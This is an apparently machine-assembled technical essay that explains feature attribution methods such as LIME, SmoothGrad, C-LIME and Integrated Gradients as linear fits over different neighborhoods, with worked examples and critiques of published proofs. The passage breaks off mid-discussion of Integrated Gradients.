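# Feature attribution methods as local linear approximations over different neighborhoods

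## Explaining a prediction by fitting a linear model nearby

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. Such a model takes a list of input features (a defendant's age, the number of earlier offences, the length of the last stay in jail) and returns a number, such as the probability that the defendant is at high risk of reoffending. A feature attribution is a vector with one score per input feature, and each score represents that feature's contribution to the prediction. The methods are applied to a finished model, often one too complicated to read directly, such as a neural network. A model in this role is usually called a black box. Below, f is the black-box model and x0 is the input whose prediction we want to explain.

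*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature attribution alongside two related problems. Data attribution relates a model's output to the training examples, and component attribution relates it to internal parts of the model, such as neurons. Feature attribution concerns only how the output depends on the input.

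### The disagreement problem

Feature attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees said results conflicted when methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, gave one of them opposite signs, or reversed the order of two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. They did not count a difference in the scores alone, because 24 of the 25 thought that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. The sample is small and came from the mailing lists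 of explainability groups, so it reflects the habits of heavy users.

The same team then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. One dataset was COMPAS, which holds seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in fewer than a tenth of the top eleven places. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001. In an online study with another 25 participants, 86% resolved such conflicts by ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them.

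Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). The method Integrated Gradients divides the change in output between a baseline and the actual input among the features. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. With baseline (0, 0), the scores for x1 and x2 are ½ and ½. With baseline (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, since only x2 changes on the way to (1, 1). Both pairs of scores are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

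*GRANITE* (2026) presents a method for finding regions of the input space where explanations agree. It similarly defines disagreement between two explanations of the same kind as a difference caused by how they remove features or treat interactions between features.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a diagnosis that covers more methods, including those that never remove a feature. They argue that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to f near x0, but use different changed copies of x0 and minimise different measures of error. Earlier authors had linked some of these methods, but in smaller groups. Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation fits well everywhere.

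### Masks, baselines and an example function

A perturbation is a changed copy of the input. Two ways to make one are adding random noise to every feature and switching features off with a mask. A mask is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. A one keeps the feature's value, and a zero sets it to the baseline. The baseline is zero for every feature unless stated otherwise, so applying a mask means multiplying the input by it, entry by entry.

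A small function is enough to show what each method does:

f(x1, x2) = x1³ + x1·x2²

The input to explain is (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). With two features there are four masks.

| Mask | Perturbed input | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 01 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 11 | (1, 2) | 5 |

The first feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1. The second feature has no effect alone, but adds 4 when the first is present. Dividing the total of 5 between the two features therefore requires a choice about how to allocate those 4 units, and the function does not determine that choice.

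Some methods use gradients instead of masks. The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the output changes with one feature. For this function it is (3x1² + x2², 2x1x2), which equals (7, 4) at the input and (0, 0) at the baseline.

### Local function approximation

The idea of explaining a prediction with a simple local model goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). They argued that an explanation of a complex model usually can't be completely faithful unless it is the model itself, but that it should at least match the model's behaviour near the input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), generates perturbed copies of the input, runs f on each, and fits a simple model g, called the surrogate, to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closer to the input. When g is linear,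 its weights are the attribution. LIME picks the g that minimises the sum of its mismatch with f near the input and a penalty on its complexity.

Han and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition, which they call local function approximation (LFA). Let ξ be random noise with distribution Z, and let x_ξ = x0 ⊕ ξ be the perturbed input, where ⊕ is some operation that combines the input with the noise. The explanation is

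g* = arg min over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

In words: for each candidate surrogate g, take the loss ℓ between f and g at a perturbed input, average it over the noise, and keep the candidate with the smallest average. Four choices complete the recipe:

- the class G of surrogates, which for all eight methods is the linear functions
- the neighborhood, meaning the probability distribution of the perturbed inputs, which Z determines together with the operator
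- the loss ℓ
- the operator ⊕, which is addition for some methods and multiplication for others

Unlike in LIME, there is no separate penalty for complexity. Simplicity comes from the choice of G, though a user can add a penalty to the loss.

The eight methods need only two losses. Squared-error loss compares outputs:

(f(x_ξ) − g(x_ξ))²

Gradient-matching loss compares slopes:

‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g(x_ξ)‖²

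where both gradients are with respect to the noise ξ. For additive noise these are the ordinary gradients at the perturbed input. A linear surrogate has the same gradient everywhere, so with additive noise the minimiser of the gradient-matching loss is simply the average gradient of f over the neighborhood.

The example function shows the effect of these choices. We hold x2 at 2, perturb x1 to one of two equally likely values, 1 − h and 1 + h, and fit a straight line in x1 with an intercept. With h = 0.1, the least-squares line has slope 7.01, close to the derivative of 7 at the input. With h = 1, the perturbed inputs are (0, 2) and (2, 2), where f is 0 and 16, so the line has slope 8. If we keep h = 1 but change the loss to gradient matching, the best slope is 10, the mean of the derivatives of f in x1 at the two points, 4 and 16. The score of x1 is thus 7.01, 8 or 10 for the same model,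 input and class of surrogate, and each score is exactly optimal for its own fit.

Han and colleagues do not admit every loss. A loss is valid if its expected value is zero exactly when f and g agree at every perturbed input in the neighborhood:

E[ ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ) ] = 0 ⇔ f(x_ξ) = g(x_ξ) for all ξ drawn from Z

The condition ensures that a valid loss returns f itself whenever f belongs to the surrogate class and the perturbations cover the whole input domain. An explanation method that fails on a model as simple as its own surrogate would be hard to trust on other models.

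Squared error satisfies the condition as written. Gradient matching satisfies it only up to a constant, because two functions with equal gradients can differ by a constant. For a surrogate g(x) = w·x + b, the fit finds the weights w but not the intercept b, which Han and colleagues propose to set to f(0). Attribution uses only the weights, so the choice of intercept doesn't affect it. Their proof also requires the noise to be continuous. On the two-point neighborhood with h = 1, for example, the line of slope 8 agrees with f at both points but has a gradient-matching loss of 40. None of the eight methods has this problem, because Han and colleagues pair gradient matching only with continuous noise.

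### How the framework differs from LIME, and the eight methods

Han and colleagues distinguish their framework from the LIME algorithm, which is both the origin of the idea and one of the eight cases. LFA requires f and g to have the same input domain. LIME often doesn't meet this requirement because its surrogate takes a vector of zeros and ones (word present or absent, image patch shown or greyed out), while the model may take continuous numbers. LFA also requires the loss to meet the validity condition, a requirement LIME doesn't impose. Finally, Han and colleagues recommend splitting the perturbed inputs into training, validation and test sets, as in any other fitting problem. To their knowledge, implementations of LIME skip this, so the surrogate can overfit a small set of perturbations.

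The table shows which instance of LFA they match to each method, and the last column gives the scale of the resulting scores. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Method | Perturbed input | Noise ξ | Loss | Scale of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | x0 + ξ | normal with standard deviation σ, as σ → 0 | gradient matching | slope |
| SmoothGrad | x0 + ξ | normal with standard deviation σ | gradient matching | slope |
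| C-LIME | x0 + ξ | normal with standard deviation σ | squared error | slope |
| Integrated Gradients | ξ·x0 | one number, uniform on (0, 1) | gradient matching | contribution |
| Gradient × Input | ξ·x0 | one number, uniform on (a, 1), as a → 1 | gradient matching | contribution |
| LIME | x0 ⊙ ξ | masks, weighted by the exponential kernel | squared error | contribution |
| KernelSHAP | x0 ⊙ ξ | masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | squared error | contribution |
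| Occlusion | x0 ⊙ (1 − ξ) | masks with a single one, which marks the feature to remove | squared error | contribution |

A kernel here assigns each mask a weight in the fit. The exponential kernel gives more weight to masks that leave the perturbed input close to x0. The Shapley kernel's weights depend only on how many ones the mask contains. Occlusion differs slightly because its surrogate fits the drop in output when one feature is removed, not the output itself.

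### Slope scale and contribution scale

The distinction in the last column of the table, between the slope scale and the contribution scale, accounts for part of the disagreement between methods. Take a model with one feature, f(x) = 3x, at the input x = 2 with baseline 0. A reasonable score on the slope scale is 3, the change in output per unit of x. A reasonable score on the contribution scale is 6, the amount the output rises as x goes from the baseline to its actual value. If the feature is a length and its unit changes from metres to centimetres, the slope falls to 0.03 and the contribution stays at 6. If the baseline moves to 1 instead, the slope stays at 3 and the contribution falls to 3. Contributions, unlike slopes in general, can also satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to f at the input minus f at the baseline. For the two-feature example function, completeness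 means that the two scores sum to 5.

Within LFA, the scale depends on whether the surrogate takes the perturbed input or the mask. In the one-feature model, a mask ξ that is either 0 or 1 gives a perturbed input of 2ξ and an output of 6ξ. A surrogate w·x that takes the perturbed input must satisfy 2wξ = 6ξ, so w is 3. A surrogate w·ξ that takes the mask must satisfy wξ = 6ξ, so w is 6. Han and colleagues state more generally that, for a linear model with several features, methods with additive noise return the model's weights, and the five methods with multiplicative noise return each weight times the feature's value.

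The proofs in their appendix use the second kind of surrogate for all five of those methods, so f takes the masked or scaled input and g takes only ξ. Zero loss then means that f(x_ξ) equals g(ξ), but their validity condition requires f(x_ξ) to equal g(x_ξ). The proofs also fit a surrogate on masks to a model on continuous inputs, which is what they object to in LIME. They acknowledge the mismatch and propose a corrected loss, but it changes the scores, so the methods in common use are the uncorrected ones.

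Comparing the order of the features instead of the numbers doesn't solve the problem of differing units, because the order also depends on the scale. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed compared explanations this way. At the input (1, 2), the gradient of the example function is (7, 4), which ranks x1 first, but multiplying each entry by the feature's value gives (7, 8), which ranks x2 first.

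The measurements on COMPAS fit this explanation well. The two methods that measure slopes, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other, as did the two that measure contributions, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. All four pairings across the two groups disagreed strongly. But the difference between slopes and contributions cannot explain all the disagreement between gradient methods. On single pixels of images, the other pairs, including those that share a scale, disagreed about as badly as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did.

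## Gaussian noise around the input: gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME

The three methods that use normally distributed (Gaussian) noise are Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Their perturbed inputs are centred on x0, and the standard deviation σ sets how widely they spread.

Vanilla Gradients uses the gradient of f at x0 as the attribution. For an image classifier, f is the score of one class, and the gradient has an entry for every pixel. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that maps of these entries look noisy, with high values on seemingly random pixels. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates at very small scales. In one example, they moved an image in a random direction by too little for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply.

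Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x0) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x0 + ξᵢ), with each ξᵢ drawn from Normal(0, σ²)

C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME, was introduced in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021). Like SmoothGrad, it samples copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, but it uses only the outputs of f at those copies, so it works even when the model's gradients are unavailable. It fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares and returns the coefficients. Unlike LIME, it gives all copies equal weight, on the grounds that Gaussian samples already tend to lie near the input, and it has no penalty on complexity.

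### SmoothGrad as the best match to the gradients

With additive noise, the best weights under gradient-matching loss are the average gradient, and the proof is short. Over n noisy copies, a linear surrogate with weights w has the average loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(x0 + ξᵢ) − w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Σ (∇f(x0 + ξᵢ) − w) = 0, so w is the mean of the n gradients, which is the SmoothGrad formula. Han and colleagues point out that the match is exact when both methods use the same n perturbations, even for small n. It also holds for any noise distribution.

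For the example function at (1, 2), the derivative in x1 at a noisy copy is 3(1 + ξ1)² + (2 + ξ2)². The noise averages to 0 and its square averages to σ², so the expected score of x1 is 3(1 + σ²) + (4 + σ²) = 7 + 4σ². The derivative in x2 is 2(1 + ξ1)(2 + ξ2), which averages to 4 for any σ because the noise in the two features is independent.

| σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 7 | 4 |
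| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 |

The averaging has to keep the signs of the gradients. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the negative slopes on the left cancel the positive slopes on the right, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for every σ. The average of the absolute slopes would be about 1.6σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs, but Han and colleagues exclude unsigned methods from their framework because such scores can't recover a negative weight. Keeping the signs also has a drawback, since x gets a score of 0 in this example even though any change in it raises the output. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove more generally that when the noise is symmetric around the input, an average of signed gradients reflects only the part of f that is antisymmetric around that input.

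### C-LIME and Stein's lemma

Write a = x0 + ξ for a noisy copy. With unlimited samples, C-LIME picks the w and b that minimise

E[ (f(a) − w·a − b)² ]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, which means that the errors of the fit average to zero. The derivative with respect to w is also zero, which then means that the errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Together these conditions give Σw = cov(a, f(a)), or

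w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) is the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. If the noise is independent across features with variance σ², each feature's score is its covariance with the output divided by σ².

No gradient appears in this formula. The link to SmoothGrad is Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution. It states that for Gaussian a,

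cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]

Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ turns the left side into C-LIME's weights and the right side into the expected SmoothGrad scores. This equality is Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues. It holds for any invertible Σ, so the noise can be correlated across features.

The lemma is easier to understand with one feature. Suppose a straight line joins each pair of noisy copies on the graph of f. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes of these lines, with more weight on pairs that are farther apart. Each line's slope is the average derivative of f between its ends. The least-squares slope is therefore also a weighted average of the derivative, and the weight at each point depends on how many pairs straddle it and how far apart they are. For Gaussian noise, these weights are the Gaussian density, which is how SmoothGrad weights the derivative.

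For the example function, the same result follows without derivatives. The covariance of ξ1 with the output is 7σ² + 4σ⁴, and dividing by σ² gives 7 + 4σ² again. The fit also has an intercept, which makes the surrogate's value at the input equal to the average output over the cloud, 5 + 4σ². At σ = 1 that value is 9, while f(1, 2) is 5, so the scores (11, 4) are the slopes of a plane that lies 4 above the prediction being explained.

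Stein's lemma requires that f can be recovered by integrating its derivative, which rules out jumps. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size, which is too weak. For example, suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but C-LIME at x0 = 0 returns about 0.4/σ because the output rises with x. The lemma applies to neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), because these networks have kinks but no jumps. Decision trees and forests change only at jumps, so SmoothGrad gives zeros for them, while C-LIME can still give a useful answer.

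### Why the noise has to be Gaussian

Smooth functions can break the agreement as well if the noise has another shape. Take f(x) = x³ and noise u uniform on [−1, 1], for which u² averages to 1/3 and u⁴ to 1/5. The average gradient is

E[3(x0 + u)²] = 3x0² + 1

The least-squares slope is the covariance of u with (x0 + u)³ divided by the variance of u:

(3x0² · 1/3 + 1/5) / (1/3) = 3x0² + 0.6

Both fits are optimal for the same model and the same neighborhood, yet they differ by 0.4 however many samples we draw. The gap follows from the argument about pairs. With uniform noise, more pairs straddle the middle of the interval than a point near its edge. Least squares therefore weights the derivative at a distance u from the input in proportion to 1 − u², while gradient matching weights the whole interval equally. When x0 = 0, the derivative of x³ plus a constant is smallest in the middle of the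 interval, so least squares gives a smaller slope.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) writes SmoothGrad as a squared-error fit under Gaussian noise, and also includes versions with uniform noise and with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Only the Gaussian version can be read as an average gradient over its own samples. For x³ at 0, with all three distributions scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and no penalty on the weights, the average gradient is 3 in each case, but the least-squares slope is 1.8 for uniform noise, 3 for Gaussian noise and 6 for Laplace noise.

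A penalty also breaks the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues derive the weights of C-LIME with a penalty λ‖w‖² as (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). With independent noise, this multiplies every score by σ²/(σ² + λ), which preserves the ranking but shrinks the scores. With σ = 1 and λ = 1, the example scores fall from (11, 4) to (5.5, 2).

### The limit of vanishing noise

As σ shrinks, the samples concentrate around the input x0, and the average gradient approaches the gradient at x0. In the example, 7 + 4σ² tends to 7. Vanilla Gradients is thus the limiting case of SmoothGrad and, by Stein's lemma, of C-LIME without a penalty. With a fixed penalty λ, C-LIME's scores would instead tend to zero, because they are multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ).

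Han and colleagues prove the limit by assuming that the gradient has compact support, meaning it is zero outside some bounded region. Even a linear model violates this assumption. The proof mainly needs the gradient to be continuous at x0. The gradient must also grow slowly enough that rare, distant samples don't dominate the average, and polynomial growth is slow enough. The example function meets both conditions, but a ReLU unit fails the first at its kink. Its average slope at 0 is ½ for every σ, because half the samples fall on the flat side, but it has no derivative there for the average to converge to. At any input off the kinks, a ReLU network is linear in a small enough region, so the limit holds.

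Han and colleagues also checked the limit numerically, with a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. On 100 test inputs, the SmoothGrad explanations converged to the plain gradients, as expected from the theory.

### Stability and the number of samples

Smoothing should make explanations less sensitive to small changes in the input. Agarwal and colleagues express this as Lipschitz continuity: the explanations of two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. If the length of the gradient of f never exceeds ∇f_max, they give the constant as

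L = ∇f_max / (2σ)

for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME in expectation. The number of features doesn't enter. More noise gives a smaller L and so more stable explanations.

The constant is too small by a factor of 2. For f(x) = |x|, the slope is never steeper than 1, so the bound allows the SmoothGrad score to change at a rate of at most 0.5/σ, but at x = 0 it changes at about 0.8/σ. The error comes from a lemma that equates the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. With the lemma corrected, the same proof gives L = ∇f_max/σ, which is still proportional to 1/σ.

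These guarantees concern expected explanations, while real ones use finite samples. Two bounds state how many samples n bring an explanation within a distance ε of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. In both, d is the number of features and C an unspecified constant. For SmoothGrad, with bounded gradients:

n ≥ C (∇f_max/ε)² ln(d/δ)

For C-LIME, with outputs of f between −1 and 1:

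n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x0‖, ‖x0‖, 1/σ²)²

In both cases, halving the error takes about four times as many samples when ε is small. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a result of the same form for SmoothGrad, in which the error falls as one over the square root of the sample size. The two bounds otherwise differ greatly. For example, with 15 features, ‖x0‖ = √15, σ = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, a maximum gradient of 1 and both constants C set to 1, the bounds give about 570 samples for SmoothGrad and about 128,000 for C-LIME. Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the methods, since each gradient supplies d numbers and each output only one.

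The C-LIME bound is also proved for a slightly different method, a least-squares fit without an intercept on uncentred inputs, which forces the surrogate through the origin. For the example function at σ = 1, the expected weights of that fit are about (9.3, 0.7) instead of (11, 4), so the bound does not cover C-LIME as Theorem 1 describes it.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured convergence on three classification datasets:

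- 1,000 simulated points with two features
- financial data on 10,503 Polish companies, with 15 features, for predicting bankruptcy
- 12,330 online shopping sessions, with 11 features, for predicting a purchase

For each dataset, they trained a small neural network with ten units per hidden layer, and the best networks reached test accuracies of 96.3% to 99.8%. With σ² = 1, the average distance between SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations became small on all three datasets by about 100 perturbations. To test stability, they compared the explanation of each test input with those of ten close neighbours and recorded the largest difference. For SmoothGrad, this difference levelled off by about 200 perturbations, sooner than for C-LIME and at a lower value. On the bankruptcy data, convergence was slower for a network that they had stopped training at 86% accuracy.

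The C-LIME bound grows without limit as σ approaches 0, but in the experiments smaller values of σ² (0.1 and 0.01) gave faster convergence. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case treatment of the sampled covariance matrix. The example function suggests another reason. At σ = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error of the x1 score is about 0.38 for SmoothGrad and 0.62 for C-LIME, and both errors shrink roughly in proportion to σ. A smooth function is nearly linear in a small neighborhood, so a few samples are enough to find its slope. The C-LIME bound assumes only that the outputs are bounded, so it must also cover functions that are jagged at every scale.

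These networks were small and smooth, and none had more than 15 inputs. On images, the two methods can need very different numbers of samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 noisy copies, but least squares with each of 100,000 pixels as a feature needs more than 100,000 outputs for a unique solution. Tan and colleagues obtained stable explanations of images from 200 to 400 samples with Gaussian noise, but LIME-style explanations use a limited number of image patches as features, which keeps d small.

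### What σ decides

σ sets the size of the input changes that the scores describe. A very small σ gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a large σ gives the average trend over changes of about that size. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled the features of the two real datasets to a standard deviation of 1 and, in their main experiments, used noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their explanations therefore describe how a company's predicted risk varies as its figures change by as much as companies typically differ from one another, which is reasonable to ask about but hardly local.

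Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the effect in terms of frequencies. The gradient exaggerates fast oscillations of f, and the noise averages them out. For f(x) = sin(ωx) at 0, the SmoothGrad score is ω·exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest when ω = 1/σ. The score is therefore most sensitive to a different band of frequencies at each σ, and changing σ can reverse the ranking of features. For f(x1, x2) = sin(x1) + 0.3·sin(10·x2), the plain gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 3), which ranks x2 first. At σ = 0.2 the scores are about (0.98, 0.41), which ranks x1 first. The x2 term oscillates ten times as fast as the x1 term but has less than a third of its amplitude.

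Mehrpanah and colleagues make the same claim for a variant that averages squared gradients, but it is doubtful there because squared gradients can't cancel. For sin(ωx), their average tends to ω²/2 as σ grows, so higher frequencies still produce larger values.

In practice, SmoothGrad maps of image classifiers are sensitive to σ. *SAM* (2020) compared maps made with σ = 0.2 to maps of the same images made with 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed considerably for two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet, and much less for robust versions of the same networks. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes a trade-off: smoothing can make a map more stable when the network is retrained, but can also take it further from the original gradient. Calling that distance a loss of fidelity assumes that the plain gradient is the right answer. Under LFA, the smoothed map is the best linear fit for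 a wider neighborhood, where the plain gradient would fit worse.

σ is also easy to misread as a radius. In d dimensions, a Gaussian sample typically lies about σ√d from the input, so with 10,000 features most samples are about 100σ away. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that their explanations fitted best in neighborhoods with a radius larger than σ. Using one σ for all features also assumes that they have comparable units, since noise of 1 is large for a length in metres and tiny for one in millimetres. For images, adding independent noise to every pixel produces grainy pictures unlike the training data. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which concerns weather forecasting, lists this out-of-distribution error among the known weaknesses of SmoothGrad.

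Smilkov and colleagues chose σ by eye. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave sharp maps that still followed the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose computing σ by choosing the noise whose frequency band overlaps most with the frequencies in f. Either method can produce a σ without anyone deciding what size of change the explanation should describe. A bank that wants to know how a loan decision responds to a typical yearly change in income can set σ for that feature from income data.

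## The straight path from a baseline: Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input also use the gradient of f, but they take it at points on the straight line between the baseline and x0 instead of in a cloud around x0. They then multiply each entry by the difference between the feature's value at x0 and its baseline value, which puts the scores on the contribution scale.

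Gradient × Input, the simpler method, multiplies each feature's value by the partial derivative of f with respect to that feature at x0. People debugging a linear model often do the same with its coefficients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this a reasonable starting point but object that it fails where f is flat. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 with baseline 0, the whole increase in output is due to x, but Gradient × Input gives x a score of 0 because the derivative there is 0.

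### Definition and completeness

To avoid this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along the whole line. For a baseline x′, the Integrated Gradients score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (x0 − x′)ᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + t(x0 − x′)) dt

where ∂ᵢf is the derivative of f in feature i, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. It averages ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which is the full change in output.

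Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness in general, and the proof takes two lines. As t increases, each feature moves at the constant rate (x0 − x′)ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(x′ + t(x0 − x′)) = Σᵢ (x0 − x′)ᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x′ + t(x0 − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to f(x0) − f(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that this property is useful because it lets us read each score as one feature's contribution to the change in output.

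For the example function, the points on the line are (t, 2t) and the gradient there is (7t², 4t²). Since t² averages 1/3, the average gradient is (7/3, 4/3). Multiplying by the input (1, 2) gives scores of (7/3, 8/3), which sum to 5. The term x1³ contributes 1, all of which goes to x1. The term x1·x2² contributes the other 4, with 4/3 going to x1 and 8/3 to x2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients always divides such a product in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2.

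Every path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, so completeness alone does not determine this division. Raising x1 first and then x2 gives scores of (1, 4), while the reverse order gives (5, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues use a result from the economics of cost sharing to show that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other conditions: the scores are linear in f, unused features score zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. They choose the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines.

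"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" states completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. This condition is slightly too weak, because the line from baseline to input can lie entirely within the set of points where the function isn't differentiable. For example, max(x1, x2) has a kink wherever x1 = x2, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Software usually takes the slope of max(0, u) at u = 0 to be 0. If the network computes the maximum as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), the scores are then (0, 1), and if it computes x1 + max(0, x2 − x1), they are (1, 0). Both pairs satisfy completeness, but they differ for the same function and give interchangeable features unequal scores.

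### The derivation by gradient matching

Han and colleagues obtain the same formula, for a zero baseline, as a local function approximation. They perturb the input to x_ξ = x0 ⊙ ξ, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1, and fit the surrogate g(ξ) = w·ξ, whose gradient is w. By the chain rule, the derivative of f(x0 ⊙ ξ) in ξᵢ is the feature's value times ∂ᵢf(x_ξ). The expected gradient-matching loss is therefore

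L(w) = E ‖ x0 ⊙ ∇f(x_ξ) − w ‖²

As with SmoothGrad, the best w is the mean of what it has to match:

w = x0 ⊙ E[∇f(x_ξ)]

If x_ξ is spread evenly along the line from 0 to x0, this is Integrated Gradients.

Gradient × Input is the limit obtained by drawing the scaling factor from the interval (a, 1) and letting a approach 1, so that all perturbed inputs move towards x0. For the example function, t² averages (1 + a + a²)/3 over this interval, which gives these scores:

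| a | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Integrated Gradients) | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 4.67 | 8.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.32 | 7.23 | 13.55 |
| a → 1 (Gradient × Input) | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The sum in each row is (f(x0) − f(a·x0)) / (1 − a), the average rate at which the output rises with the scaling factor. At a = 0 the divisor is 1, so the rate equals the total change. As a approaches 1, the sum approaches the rate at the input. Here the output along the line is 5t³, so that rate is 15, three times the output being explained.

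The ratio between the two scores is the same in every row because both terms of the example function have degree 3. A network of ReLU units without bias terms has degree 1, so doubling the input doubles the output. Its gradient is constant along the line, and the two methods agree exactly. Bias terms break this agreement. The flat example has them, and there Gradient × Input gives 0 while Integrated Gradients gives 1.

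In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points, the last of which is x0, approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in output, and increasing m if they do not. For the example function, the scores sum to 5.38 with 20 points and 5.15 with 50. With a single point, the formula is Gradient × Input.

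The LFA version draws its scaling factors at random, so it needs more points than even spacing does for the same accuracy. For the example function, the sum has a standard error of about 0.14 with 1,000 random draws, the number Han and colleagues used in their experiments, compared with an error of about 0.03 with 300 evenly spaced points.

### One scaling factor or one per feature

Han and colleagues define ξ for Integrated Gradients in two different ways, and neither definition, as written, gives Integrated Gradients. In the table that matches methods to neighborhoods, including its published version, ξ is a single number, while in the appendix proof it is a vector with one entry per feature.

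Suppose first that ξ is a single number. The derivative of f(ξ·x0) with respect to ξ is then also a single number, the rate of change along the line. The surrogate becomes (w1 + w2)·ξ, with derivative w1 + w2. For the example function, the loss is

E[ (15ξ² − (w1 + w2))² ]

and its minimum is at w1 + w2 = 5. The pair (7/3, 8/3) attains this minimum, but so do (5, 0) and (100, −95). The fit determines the sum of the scores and leaves the division between the features open.

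Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) encountered the same problem with a different loss in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They rate an explanation by how well it predicts the change in output under a chosen distribution of perturbations. They show that when the only perturbation is the full step from the input to the baseline, an explanation is optimal exactly when its scores, multiplied by that step, are complete. This condition gives only one equation, regardless of the number of features.

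The natural reading of the proof is that ξ is a vector whose entries are independent and uniform on (0, 1). The perturbed inputs (ξ1, 2ξ2) then fill the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1, 2). The score of x1 is the average of 3ξ1² + 4ξ2², which is 7/3 as before. The score of x2 is the average of 8·ξ1·ξ2, which is 8 · ½ · ½ = 2. These scores differ from those of Integrated Gradients, and their sum of 13/3 does not satisfy completeness.

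Each of these scores is the average change in output when one feature moves from its baseline to its actual value while the other is held at a random level between its own baseline and actual value. The scores differ from Integrated Gradients because the product of two independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/4, while the square of one such number averages 1/3.

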